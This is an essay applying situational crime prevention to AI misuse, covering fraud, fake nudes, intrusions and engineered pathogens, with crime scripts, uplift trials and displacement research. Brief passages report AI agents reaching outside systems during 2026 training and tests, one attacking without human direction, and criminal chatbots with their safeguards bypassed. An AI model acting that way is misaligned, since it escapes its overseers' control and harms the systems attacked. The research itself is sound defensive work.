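# Situational crime prevention as a guide to layering defenses against AI misuse

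## What situational crime prevention is and how it applies to AI misuse

Situational crime prevention reduces specific kinds of crime by changing the immediate conditions in which they happen, rather than trying to change the people who commit them. Examples include steering locks, airport baggage screening and shop tags that stain a garment when a thief tears them off. Ronald Clarke and his colleagues developed the approach from the 1970s onward in the research unit of the Home Office, the British interior ministry. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) defines it by three features. The measures target highly specific forms of crime, they change the immediate environment in a systematic and lasting way, and they make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the eyes of a wide range of offenders.

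AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or commit a crime. A model can decline a harmful request, an AI company can check who its customers are, a bank can hold a suspicious payment, and a software maker can fix a flaw that an intruder would use. Each of these defenses is a layer, one of several that an offender must get past. Defenders don't have the resources to perfect every layer, so they have to choose which ones to strengthen. Criminologists have spent about fifty years studying which obstacles reduce crime.

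The right choice of defenses differs a good deal between kinds of misuse. In bulk online fraud, offenders use AI to deceive large numbers of people, most of whom lose modest sums. Other offenders turn ordinary photographs of a classmate or colleague into fake nudes, often without any technical skill. Breaking into other people's computer systems attracts everyone from beginners to state-run teams. Few people would try to make a pathogen, but one success could kill on a large scale.

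All four are crimes that people commit with AI. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) distinguishes them from crimes against AI, which exploit weaknesses in the systems themselves, and from crimes by AI. Crimes by AI have become less hypothetical. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies situational prevention to AI agents that reached real outside systems during training and tests in 2026, in one case with no human directing the attack. Misuse is a different problem because a person decides to offend and might decide otherwise.

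### Opportunity as a cause of crime

Most criminologists have tried to explain why some people become offenders. Clarke's approach began with a study he and a colleague did around 1970 of youths who ran away from training schools (residential institutions for young offenders). They found that the school's regime and surroundings explained the running away better than the youths' personalities and backgrounds did.

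The Home Office team published its general argument in 1976 as *Crime as Opportunity*, but avoided calling opportunity a cause of crime. In a 2012 retrospective, *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?*, Clarke explained that the team's evidence was mixed and that the claim had major implications for prevention. Blocking opportunities reduces crime if opportunity helps cause it. But if opportunity only determines when and where a crime happens, blocking it leads to displacement, in which offenders move to another place, time, target, method or offense.

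Some of the best evidence for the causal view comes from suicide, which is not a crime. Between 1958 and 1977, to save money, the gas industry in England and Wales gradually replaced poisonous household gas with gas free of carbon monoxide. Household gas accounted for half of all suicides at the start of the period and almost none at the end. Total suicides fell by 35 percent, deaths from gas tracked the carbon monoxide content year by year, and few people turned to other methods. The case is persuasive because the change was not meant to prevent suicide, and because people do not take the decision to end their lives lightly. If convenience affects that decision, it probably affects theft too, though this is an inference.

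Evidence from crime also supports this. When Germany enforced its helmet law, motorcycle theft fell steeply, apparently because thieves acting on impulse had no helmet and stood out in traffic without one. Clarke and Pat Mayhew also calculated that a car in a public car park was 11 times as likely to be stolen as one parked for the same length of time in its owner's driveway, and 225 times as likely as one in its owner's garage. The parking figures are weaker evidence, since car parks and garages differ in more than their security.

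In a 1998 paper for the Home Office, Clarke and the American criminologist Marcus Felson stated outright that opportunity causes crime. Clarke later went further, arguing that easy opportunities can draw in people with no prior disposition to offend, and that opportunity matters more than disposition at the moment someone decides to offend. He conceded that the evidence for these claims needed strengthening. If the first claim holds, it matters a great deal for fake nudes, because a tool that produces one in seconds gives the opportunity to people who would never have learned to edit a photograph.

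### How offenders choose

Situational prevention rests on the rational choice perspective, a modest theory of decision-making that Clarke developed with Derek Cornish. Offenders want ordinary things such as money, status, sex and excitement, and they take some account of effort, risk and reward, within the limits of their time, ability and information. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* calls this a very weak form of rationality, because offenders need not weigh all the options or care only about money.

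The weak form is enough to explain how an imperfect obstacle can work. Would-be offenders differ in how much they value what a crime would bring them, and each goes ahead if the expected reward exceeds the expected effort and risk. A measure that adds some effort stops only the people for whom the crime was barely worthwhile, so its effect depends on how many of them there are. These are the casual offenders, who give up when an offense takes more effort, rather than the determined ones, who invest time and skill to get past obstacles.

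Offenders' decisions depend on the effort and risk they perceive. Gloria Laycock studied a heavily publicized scheme in three South Wales villages in which householders marked their property. Burglary fell because local offenders had come to believe in the scheme, even though the real risk to them had not risen.

People who might misuse AI seem to make the same calculation. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analyzed 163 conversations from 21 cybercrime forums during the first seven months of 2025. The participants were curious about criminal uses of AI, but they doubted that it worked well and worried about how it would affect their business models and security. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the doubts about performance are probably more outdated than the worries about security.

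A second theory, routine activity theory, describes the circumstances of the crime. Lawrence Cohen and Felson proposed in 1979 that a direct predatory crime can happen only when a likely offender and a suitable target meet without a capable guardian present, meaning someone or something able to protect the target. They used the theory to explain why American burglary rose between 1960 and 1970 without assuming that the number of likely offenders had grown. More homes stood empty during the day as more women took jobs and more people lived alone, and televisions had become light enough to carry off.

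Later writers added further roles, including place managers, who control the setting where a crime could happen. Clarke proposed "crime facilitators", the tools that particular crimes need, such as cars, credit cards and weapons. An AI model used by a fraudster is a facilitator in this sense. The company that runs the model on its own servers can act as a place manager, a role that UNODC's *Situational crime prevention*, a United Nations teaching module, assigns to internet providers and platform moderators. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or alter them outside the developer's control, so a downloaded copy has no such manager.

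The theory does not fit online crime perfectly. It originally required the offender and the target to be in the same place at the same time, but an online fraudster may never come near the victim. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that criminologists have disputed extending the theory to networks and that later research has partly supported the extension. Applying the theory online means looking for guardians at the points an offense must pass through, such as a mail service, a social platform or a bank.

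### The 25 techniques and the defenses against AI misuse

Clarke's list of preventive techniques grew from 12 in 1992 to 16 in 1997 and 25 in 2003. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* arranges them in a grid of five strategies:

- Increase the effort: an immobilizer stops a thief from simply driving a car away.
- Increase the risks: better street lighting lets passers-by see what is going on.
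- Reduce the rewards: an ink tag ruins the stolen dress.
- Reduce provocations: separate enclosures keep rival soccer fans from fighting.
- Remove excuses: a sign in the shop reads "Shoplifting is stealing".

Defenses against AI misuse, such as refusals, filters and access controls, fit into the same grid. In a refusal, the model itself declines a harmful request, as it learned to do in training. A filter is a separate system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. An access control is a rule on who may use a model or a capability, which the provider enforces through identity checks, user tiers or account bans.

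| Defense | Technique in the grid | Strategy | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Control tools | Increase effort | The offender's tool |
| Access controls | Control tools; reduce anonymity | Increase effort and risk | The offender's tool |
| Checks on buyers of synthetic DNA | Control tools | Increase effort | The offender's materials |
| Software patches, stronger logins | Target harden | Increase effort | The victim's system |
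| Monitoring of accounts for abuse | Strengthen formal surveillance | Increase risk | The AI service as a setting |
| Holding payments, taking down images | Deny benefits | Reduce rewards | The proceeds |
| Withholding details of attack methods | Discourage imitation | Reduce provocations | Information |
| Usage rules, warnings at the moment of a request | Set rules; alert conscience | Remove excuses | The offender's justification |

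Some placements in the grid are debatable. Access controls on models belong with restrictions on guns and spray paint, because a person who misuses a model wants something to use on a victim elsewhere. One could also treat an AI service as a facility and place these controls under "control access to facilities", a separate technique meant for entry phones and card-operated doors.

The most important distinction in the table is between controlling tools and hardening targets. Refusals, filters and access controls all try to keep a capability from offenders. Target hardening makes the person or thing attacked harder to harm, whatever tools the offender has. Intruders can't exploit a patched flaw, whether they use the best AI model or no AI at all. A refusal helps only if the offender needs that model and has no good substitute. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much more an offender achieves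 with AI than with the other means available.

Controlling the tools of crime has a respectable record where the tool makes a large difference. In the mid-1980s the homicide rate in the United States was eight times that of England and Wales, while rates for most other crimes differed little. Clarke and Mayhew attributed the gap to much wider ownership of guns, especially handguns, in the United States. Knives were on sale in both countries but were evidently a poor substitute. Control can also work without taking the tool away. After New Jersey introduced Caller-ID, which shows the number of an incoming call, obscene and annoying calls fell by about 25 percent. Callers still had telephones but had lost their anonymity. Identity checks on users of AI models rely on much the same effect.

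Target hardening has to reach each potential victim, and some victims can do little to protect themselves. A company can patch its servers, but a teenager whose photographs are already public can do almost nothing to stop someone from feeding them to an image model. Most of the useful defenses against that offense restrict the model or reduce what the offender gains.

The textbook chapter adds a point from Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley, who treat removing an offender's resources as a separate mechanism. Most situational measures influence the offender's choice. A burglar, for example, could still force the lock but decides not to bother. Removing a necessary resource instead reduces the offender's ability to commit the crime, so his state of mind hardly matters. The same AI safeguard can work in either way. A refusal may discourage a casual offender who could have found another way, or it may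 withhold something he could not have obtained elsewhere. Which of these happens depends on what substitutes are available to him, and very little on how the refusal is worded.

### Clarke's working procedure

The grid is a menu and does not tell anyone what to pick. For that Clarke relied on a procedure in five stages:

1. Collect data on the nature and extent of one specific crime problem.
2. Analyze the conditions that permit or facilitate it.
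3. Study the possible ways of blocking the opportunity, including their costs.
4. Put the most promising, feasible and economical measures in place.
5. Monitor the results and pass on the experience.

If the problem persists, the cycle starts again. People most often rush the first stage, and a British study by Barry Poyner and Barry Webb shows why it needs care. They found two different crimes within domestic burglary in one city. Burglars after cash and jewelry worked on foot in older houses near the center. Burglars after televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere inconspicuous to park. Poyner and Webb recommended better security and surveillance at the point of entry for the inner city, and more natural surveillance of parking places and roadways for the suburbs. A single anti-burglary policy would have missed one group or the other. "AI-enabled fraud"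 is at least as broad a label as "burglary", so it may also cover different crimes that need different defenses.

The procedure works well for frequent misuse such as fraud, which banks, police forces and platforms see often enough to count before and after a change. It works poorly for a deliberately made pathogen, because defenders have no series of past cases to analyze in the first stage and can't measure a fall in cases in the last. The textbook chapter acknowledges that designing against crimes that have not yet happened requires something other than the usual cycle of trial and measurement. For the pathogen, defenders have to rely on exercises, tests of single layers and evidence from related problems.

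### How far criminology and AI safety have met

Criminology and AI safety research have had little to do with each other. Dupont and colleagues found no criminology articles among the 1,366 references of the International AI Safety Report (apparently the 2025 edition), a large scientific review of AI risks. They attribute the gap to criminologists' lack of engagement, and argue that criminology has most to offer on malicious use, where the harm starts with a human decision.

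Some criminologists have already begun to study crimes involving AI. Greatrix, in *AI enabled future crime*, described an effort at University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime to identify the crimes that AI might make possible. *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention* (Johnson, 2024, *Security Journal*) covers online fraud, crimes involving AI and crime in virtual worlds. Johnson noted that survey estimates already put online fraud and related offenses in the United Kingdom equal in number to traditional crimes, and that researchers, police and governments have tended to react to new offenses after they appear.

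Whether older evidence applies to new tools depends on how new the crimes are. Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution*, argue that methods change but wholly new types of crime very rarely appear. A thief who intercepts the signal from a wireless car key is still stealing a car, and child abuse imagery made with AI is still child abuse imagery. They do count AI-made intimate images among the forms of offending where the law has lagged behind. On the whole, their argument supports applying the older research to AI misuse, though evidence about one method of fraud may not apply to another.

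### The objection about motives

Critics have long complained that situational prevention ignores why people offend. *The reasoning criminal vs. Homer Simpson*, a 2013 critique of the field, calls this neglect intentional because researchers take susceptibility to temptation for granted and concentrate on removing the temptation. Richard Wortley, drawing on environmental psychology, argued that situations can create the motive as well as the opportunity, through frustration, crowding or the urging of friends. A theory that starts with an already motivated offender therefore leaves out part of what situations do.

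Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, accepted enough of this criticism to add the column on provocations to the grid, but they defended the rest of the simplification. They replied that in most crimes the motive forms earlier and elsewhere, out of the offender's life and circumstances, so prevention can reasonably treat it as given. Motives are also hard to change. Clarke observed that nobody knows how to make parents love their children more, and an AI company is in no better position to settle its customers' debts or grudges.

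This is a good reason to work on situations but a weaker reason to ignore motive when ranking defenses, because motive determines how much effort an offender will put up with. A layer that deters nearly everyone who wants a fake nude of a classmate may barely delay a state-run hacking team.

Critics also complain that criminologists built the approach for street crime. Cornish and Clarke agree that the early studies concerned car thieves, burglars, robbers and vandals. Defenders point to the approach's later record. Airport screening of passengers and baggage, introduced in the early 1970s, helped reduce aircraft hijackings from about 70 a year to about 15. Changes to phone companies' systems ended cell phone cloning, a fraud that had cost as much as $800 million in a single year. Researchers have since applied the method to organized crime, suicide bombing and online child abuse images.

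Hijackers were not casual offenders, so the record answers the criticism that situational prevention works only on opportunists. Cornish and Clarke expected their techniques to affect everyone from novices to professionals, but they hoped only to reduce offending by professionals and did not promise to prevent it. The fall in hijackings from 70 to 15 was a success, and a similar fall in fraud would be too. With pathogens, however, the remaining attempts could cause nearly all of the harm, and they would come from the determined offenders whom situational measures affect least.

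## Specifying one misuse and finding where AI matters in it

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a study of a criminal forum, reports that the FBI logged more than 22,000 complaints of fraud involving AI in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million. These totals don't show what AI did in each case. Some fraudsters may have cloned a relative's voice and convinced people who would otherwise have hung up, while others may have used a chatbot to fix the spelling in a message that would have worked anyway. Stricter AI models might have prevented the losses from cloned voices, but probably not those from the corrected messages.

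A defender therefore needs to start from something much narrower than "AI misuse" or even "AI fraud", such as "strangers who phone a bank's customers, pose as its staff and persuade them to transfer money". Fake nudes also involve more than one offense. A student who makes one to humiliate a classmate needs only a tool and an audience. A stranger who threatens to publish one unless the victim pays also needs a way to collect the money, so banks and payment companies can act against the extortion but not against the bullying. Splitting an offense makes sense for as long as its versions depend on different resources or could be stopped by different people. Further splitting adds work without changing the choice of defenses.

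The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, works in a similar way. According to AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, its researchers identify areas of malicious use and then look for the critical stages at which AI could make criminals more successful.

### Crime scripts and the Misuse Chain

Finding those stages requires what criminologists call a crime script, an ordered list of the steps an offense requires, from preparation to getting away with the gains. Cornish, Clarke's co-author, set out the idea in 1994 as an aid to situational prevention. A shoplifter, for example, has to enter the shop, take the goods, get them past the door and then use or sell them. Staff can watch the shelves, a guard can watch the door, and police can watch the secondhand dealers. The offense fails if any necessary step fails, so defenders can work on whichever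 step is easiest to block, which may not involve AI.

Researchers have since written crime scripts for online offenses such as the trade in stolen data. Computer security specialists use a similar model, the "cyber kill chain", which divides an intrusion into stages.

Scripts describe what the offender does. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes a broader sequence, the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires the capabilities for a misuse and carries it out, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Defenders can therefore restrict capabilities, limit the harm or improve the response.

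The Misuse Chain adds to a script by separating AI capabilities from the other inputs a misuse needs. A model can design a toxin, but the toxin does no damage until someone makes and distributes it, and export controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict the chemicals, not information about them. The chain also continues after the offender has finished. A fake nude keeps harming its subject as long as people share it, so a platform that removes it quickly reduces the harm even after the offense has succeeded.

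Anderljung and Hazell also point out that an early measure can be worth taking because it makes a later one work. An invisible watermark doesn't stop anyone from generating an image, but it can help a platform recognize the image afterward. A log of a model's outputs may let police trace the person who requested them.

They also give a formula for weighing the harm that a measure prevents against the legitimate use it obstructs, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff:

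(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

A result above 1 means that the measure prevents more harm than the value it destroys, leaving aside the cost of running it. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and a filter blocks 90 percent of misuses and 1 percent of legitimate requests. The filter is worthwhile only if the average misuse does at least about 110 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good. Help with a pathogen would easily meet that threshold, but help with a phishing email might not, particularly since such an email can look just like ordinary marketing. None of these quantities has a meaningful average across all AI misuse, which is another reason to analyze one offense at a time.

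Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures late in the chain, because by then defenders know more about what someone has produced and how they are using it. They make exceptions when later measures work badly, the potential harm is very large, or a restriction would barely affect legitimate users.

### Scripts for the four offenses

The scripts below are deliberately general. The entries on AI are starting guesses, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

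| Offense | Step | Likely help from AI | Scarce input | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk online fraud | Gather contact details and accounts | Some | Stolen data, accounts that look genuine | Companies that hold data, platforms |
| | Prepare the story | Large | None | AI companies |
| | Reach and persuade victims | Large | Ways to contact many people | Phone companies, mail services, platforms |
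| | Collect the payment | Little | Accounts that can receive money | Banks |
| | Launder the money | Little | People and accounts to move it | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, police |
| Sexual images of real people | Obtain photographs | Little | Usually none | Platforms, the person pictured |
| | Find a tool | Little | A tool that allows it | App stores, search engines, payment companies |
| | Make the image | Nearly all of the work | A model that complies | AI companies |
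| | Share it or threaten to | Little | An audience | Platforms, schools |
| | Avoid being identified | Little | Anonymity | Platforms, police |
| Software intrusion | Choose and study a target | Large | None | The target, to a small extent |
| | Find a way in | Large | An unpatched flaw or a working login | Software makers, the target |
| | Extend access inside | Growing | Weak internal security | The target's security staff |
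| | Steal or lock data | Some | Time before anyone notices | The target's security staff |
| | Profit from it | Some | Buyers or a payment channel | Exchanges, police |
| Deliberately made pathogen | Plan | Large | Sound scientific judgment | AI companies |
| | Obtain materials and equipment | Little | Controlled or screened supplies | Suppliers |
| | Do the laboratory work | Disputed | Practical skill, a working laboratory | Laboratory managers, colleagues |
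| | Release it | Uncertain | Opportunity to act unnoticed | Police, intelligence services |

In the fraud script, AI helps most with writing and talking, while the scarce input is an account that can receive stolen money. In the pathogen script, AI helps most with planning, while the scarce input is supplies. In both cases, an offender with unlimited help from a model could still fail for lack of the scarce input, which no model can provide. Sexual images are different because the AI tool does nearly all of the offender's work and is also the scarce input. AI companies and the shops that distribute image tools therefore have more influence over this offense than over the other two.

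The image script needs the least testing. Anderljung and Hazell observe that people could always fake photographs with editing software, but making a realistic one took a lot of time. AI removes that obstacle, so the useful question is which tools will produce such an image. AISI plans to test consumer editing and image apps as well as the underlying models.

The guesses about the other three offenses need evidence from outside the model, because its exam score doesn't show whether a criminal would succeed with the model's help. Researchers have looked for that evidence in criminals' conversations and in trials that compare people with and without AI.

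### What criminals discuss

Dread is a forum on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Sundriyal and colleagues collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments that 50,761 accounts wrote in nine of its fraud-related communities between February 2018 and January 2026. They assigned the communities to six stages of fraud and searched the text for 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

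| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and infrastructure | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Use of these against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
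| Extraction | Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Only 8 of the 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI came from the last two stages. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because those stages produced less than 5 percent of all the text and would have had only about 52 mentions if AI had come up equally often everywhere. The hacking community also raises the average. Outside it, roughly one post or comment in 730 mentioned AI, compared with one in 2,200 in the last two stages. Even with both adjustments, people who discussed banks and laundering mentioned AI only about a third as often as the rest of the fraud communities did.

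AI also reached these stages late. The execution community first mentioned it in May 2024, 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, and the laundering community in February 2025. This fits the guess that AI does little to help a fraudster receive and move money. But adoption could also just be delayed, or people at the profitable end may not discuss their methods in a semi-public forum. Sundriyal and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. They would expect laundering to be the first of these operational uses to appear, since posts about it attract the most discussion.

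The study is less informative about the middle of the fraud script. Its only data on the execution stage come from a community about banks, so it doesn't directly measure how much fraudsters use AI to talk to victims. Also, word counts measure interest in a tool, which is only loosely related to how much money it brings in.

The steps in a fraud script are often carried out by different people who supply one another. About 72 percent of the accounts took part in a single stage, and only 89 accounts were active in all three of the later stages (identity, execution and extraction) and at least one earlier stage. A measure against laundering may therefore hit a small group of specialists on whom many other fraudsters depend. A change to a chatbot would not affect these specialists directly.

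Dupont and colleagues analyzed the content of 163 conversations, which contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors, whereas Sundriyal and colleagues relied mostly on counts. Participants' doubts about AI's performance mostly concerned attack code and complex operations. They had higher hopes for using AI in scams, for instance to automate the tedious work of a fraudulent call center.

The market for purpose-built criminal AI was weak. Participants discussed 27 such products, but only six more than twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or as renamed commercial chatbots with their safeguards bypassed. Some products vanished within months because nobody bought them. Free models that ran on the user's own computer attracted people who wanted privacy and fewer restrictions, though others complained that these models were far weaker than commercial ones.

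Participants were also afraid of being watched. Experienced users assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and they told others to keep confidential details out of their prompts. They also distrusted the criminal products, because they might be police traps or contain hidden code to steal what the user had stolen.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity. Their sample excluded threads about sexual images because these came mainly from low-level forums, so the findings don't apply to that offense. The sample is also limited because some contributors were probably undercover analysts, and people with a profitable method have good reason not to discuss it. Dupont and colleagues also cite early evidence from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that AI tools considerably increase the scale and profits of online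 scams.

Dupont and colleagues noted that state-sponsored attackers had already used AI to run intrusions, although the AI sometimes invented results. Forum conversations from early 2025 are therefore poor evidence of what an intruder can do with a current model.

### What trials with novices have measured

Researchers can't study pathogen-makers on a forum in the same way, so they have turned to experiments on harmless substitutes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants worked in 39 four-hour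 sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no technical help.

Participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent, and they got further through almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

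One of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, that the result surprised many experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. The trial was good evidence that high exam scores in biology did not translate directly into laboratory success. But it was a weak test of whether AI helped at all. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and so few people finished that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

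A later reanalysis also changed the explanation for the null result, which many readers had taken as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the transcripts and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND. They looked at the DNA task, which began with a design choice that needed only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this choice right. The reanalysis found that only 29 of them had gone on to use an approach that could have worked, and that the others had often followed bad advice from the model. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41 percent of the 29 but only 21 percent of the 56.

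So some of what looked like poor laboratory skill was the result of bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but they can't show that it would, since people who received better advice might have failed later for other reasons. In a related essay, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

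Other features of the trial suggest that real attempts would be harder than its tasks. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and treated each task separately, so no participant had to carry out a whole project. The trial therefore measured help with the laboratory step and gave defenders almost no evidence about help with obtaining supplies.

Newer studies report larger effects, but on computer and planning tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

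AI helps experts too. In trials of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. In September 2026 Anthropic asked specialists to rate a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on a scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists rated it equivalent to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it 0.

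The same assessment included a defensive exercise in which five teams planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists. But Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A novice working alone is the user most likely to miss them.

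The trials support a "large" entry for planning but leave the laboratory entry in dispute. Such evidence also dates quickly, as four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues were running their trial. METR's author proposed repeating large trials about twice a year and starting work on trials with expert teams, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define. The trial with 153 novices cost only $1.9 million, so the author thought finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money.

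### How uplift limits a defense on the model

A refusal, filter or access control can't prevent more harm at a step than AI adds there. Suppose offenders with AI succeed at a step *r* times as often as they would with their next best means. A perfect block sends them back to the next best means, so it prevents at most a share of 1 − 1/*r* of their successes.

The novice trial's 1.4-fold estimate implies that completely blocking AI's help would prevent about 30 percent of successes at a typical laboratory task, with a plausible range from zero to about 60 percent. For planning, Zhang's ratio of 4.2 implies about 76 percent, if accuracy on test problems is a fair guide to planning an attack. Even a perfect filter on help with laundering would prevent almost nothing, because AI seems to add very little there.

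If AI improves several independent steps, the ratios multiply, so three steps at 1.4 each would make the whole offense 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues didn't observe this, and their modeled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3. Still, a defender who looks at each step separately could miss a combined effect.

Uplift also has to include the number of attempts. Anderljung and Hazell describe an automated system from 2018 that sent personalized phishing tweets much faster than a person could, and recipients clicked on them about as often as on tweets a person wrote. A fraudster who reaches ten times as many people at the same success rate has an *r* of 10, and a perfect block would prevent up to 90 percent of the resulting frauds.

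The limit applies to what a block prevents, but a model can be useful to defenders in other ways. A company that detects a fraudster preparing a story can close the account and tell a bank or the police what it knows, and they may stop the fraud at a step where AI gave no help. The fear of monitoring that Dupont and colleagues recorded suggests this possibility already discourages some offenders.

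How much a model adds to an offender's abilities depends on the next best means available. Most uplift trials compare AI with the internet, which is the right comparison only if a blocked offender would have no other model to use. In a small trial for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection instead tested whether its new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. But a company deciding whether to restrict one model needs this comparison, because an offender it turns away may switch to another.

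## Judging whether blocked offenders will go elsewhere

An offender blocked by one AI model may use another model, try a different method or give up. The limit of 1 − 1/*r* on what a block can prevent assumes that every blocked offender carries on by the next best means. If only a share *s* carry on, a perfect block prevents 1 − *s*/*r* of the successes. With the novice trial's *r* of 1.4, a perfect block prevents about 30 percent of successes if everyone carries on and 64 percent if half give up. If a rival model is just as good, *r* equals 1, and the block prevents only the offenses of those who give up.

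Criminologists have spent decades estimating how many blocked offenders carry on, mostly for street crime.

### Kinds of displacement

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, lists five kinds of displacement. The examples from AI misuse here are hypothetical:

- Place: a fraudster whose account one AI company has closed opens an account with a competitor.
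- Time: an intruder waits for a company to relax the extra monitoring it introduced after an attack.
- Target: intruders give up on a bank that has patched its systems and break into a small supplier that has not.
- Method: a student whose image app refuses a request turns to ordinary editing software.
- Offense: a fraudster who can't get payments past the banks starts selling victims' personal details instead.

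When police jail someone who sells criminal tools, a rival may take over the customers. Guerette calls this offender replacement rather than displacement because the first offender has stopped, but it helps victims no more than displacement would.

Displacement can still leave people better off. Criminologists call it benign when the new crimes do less harm than the old ones. Robbers might turn to petty theft, or preventing 100 crimes in one area might lead to only 50 more in another. A fraudster who falls back on a weaker AI model and deceives fewer people would also be a benign case. Displacement is malign when it makes matters worse. Clarke recounts that after the New York subway bulletproofed its token booths, some attackers set fire to them with gasoline. Moving from an AI service that watches for abuse to a tool that nobody monitors could be malign, because the police would lose a possible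 warning.

The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond the places or offenses a measure targeted. Barry Poyner studied a British bus company that put cameras on five buses and saw damage and misbehavior fall across its fleet of 80. The children who caused the trouble apparently didn't know which buses had cameras. Clarke and David Weisburd call this mechanism deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far the new risk extends. They call a second mechanism discouragement, in which offenders conclude that a type of crime is no longer worth the effort. After a security scheme on a housing estate in northern England, burglary fell even in homes that had received no extra security. One likely reason is that the scheme had removed coin-operated meters from many houses, so burglars could no longer count on finding cash.

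Both mechanisms could apply to AI misuse. Someone who gets a refusal from two image apps may assume that the rest will refuse too. Forum users who suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police may suspect the same of companies that don't.

### What the reviews found

In the best-known review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of situational measures, which contained more than 570 separate checks for displacement or diffusion. They found signs of displacement in 26 percent of the checks and of diffusion in 27 percent. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare spatial displacement with the original gain, and in those the displacement was on average smaller than the gain.

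Researchers usually cite these totals when they say that displacement is uncommon and that diffusion is just as likely. Guerette's breakdown by type in the police guide is less reassuring for AI.

| Kind of move | Checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
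| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearly half of the checks looked at moves from one place to another, the only kind of change for which diffusion was more common than displacement. Across the other four kinds, researchers found displacement in 28 percent of 300 checks and diffusion in 17 percent. Only 49 checks looked at changes of method, which matter a great deal for AI.

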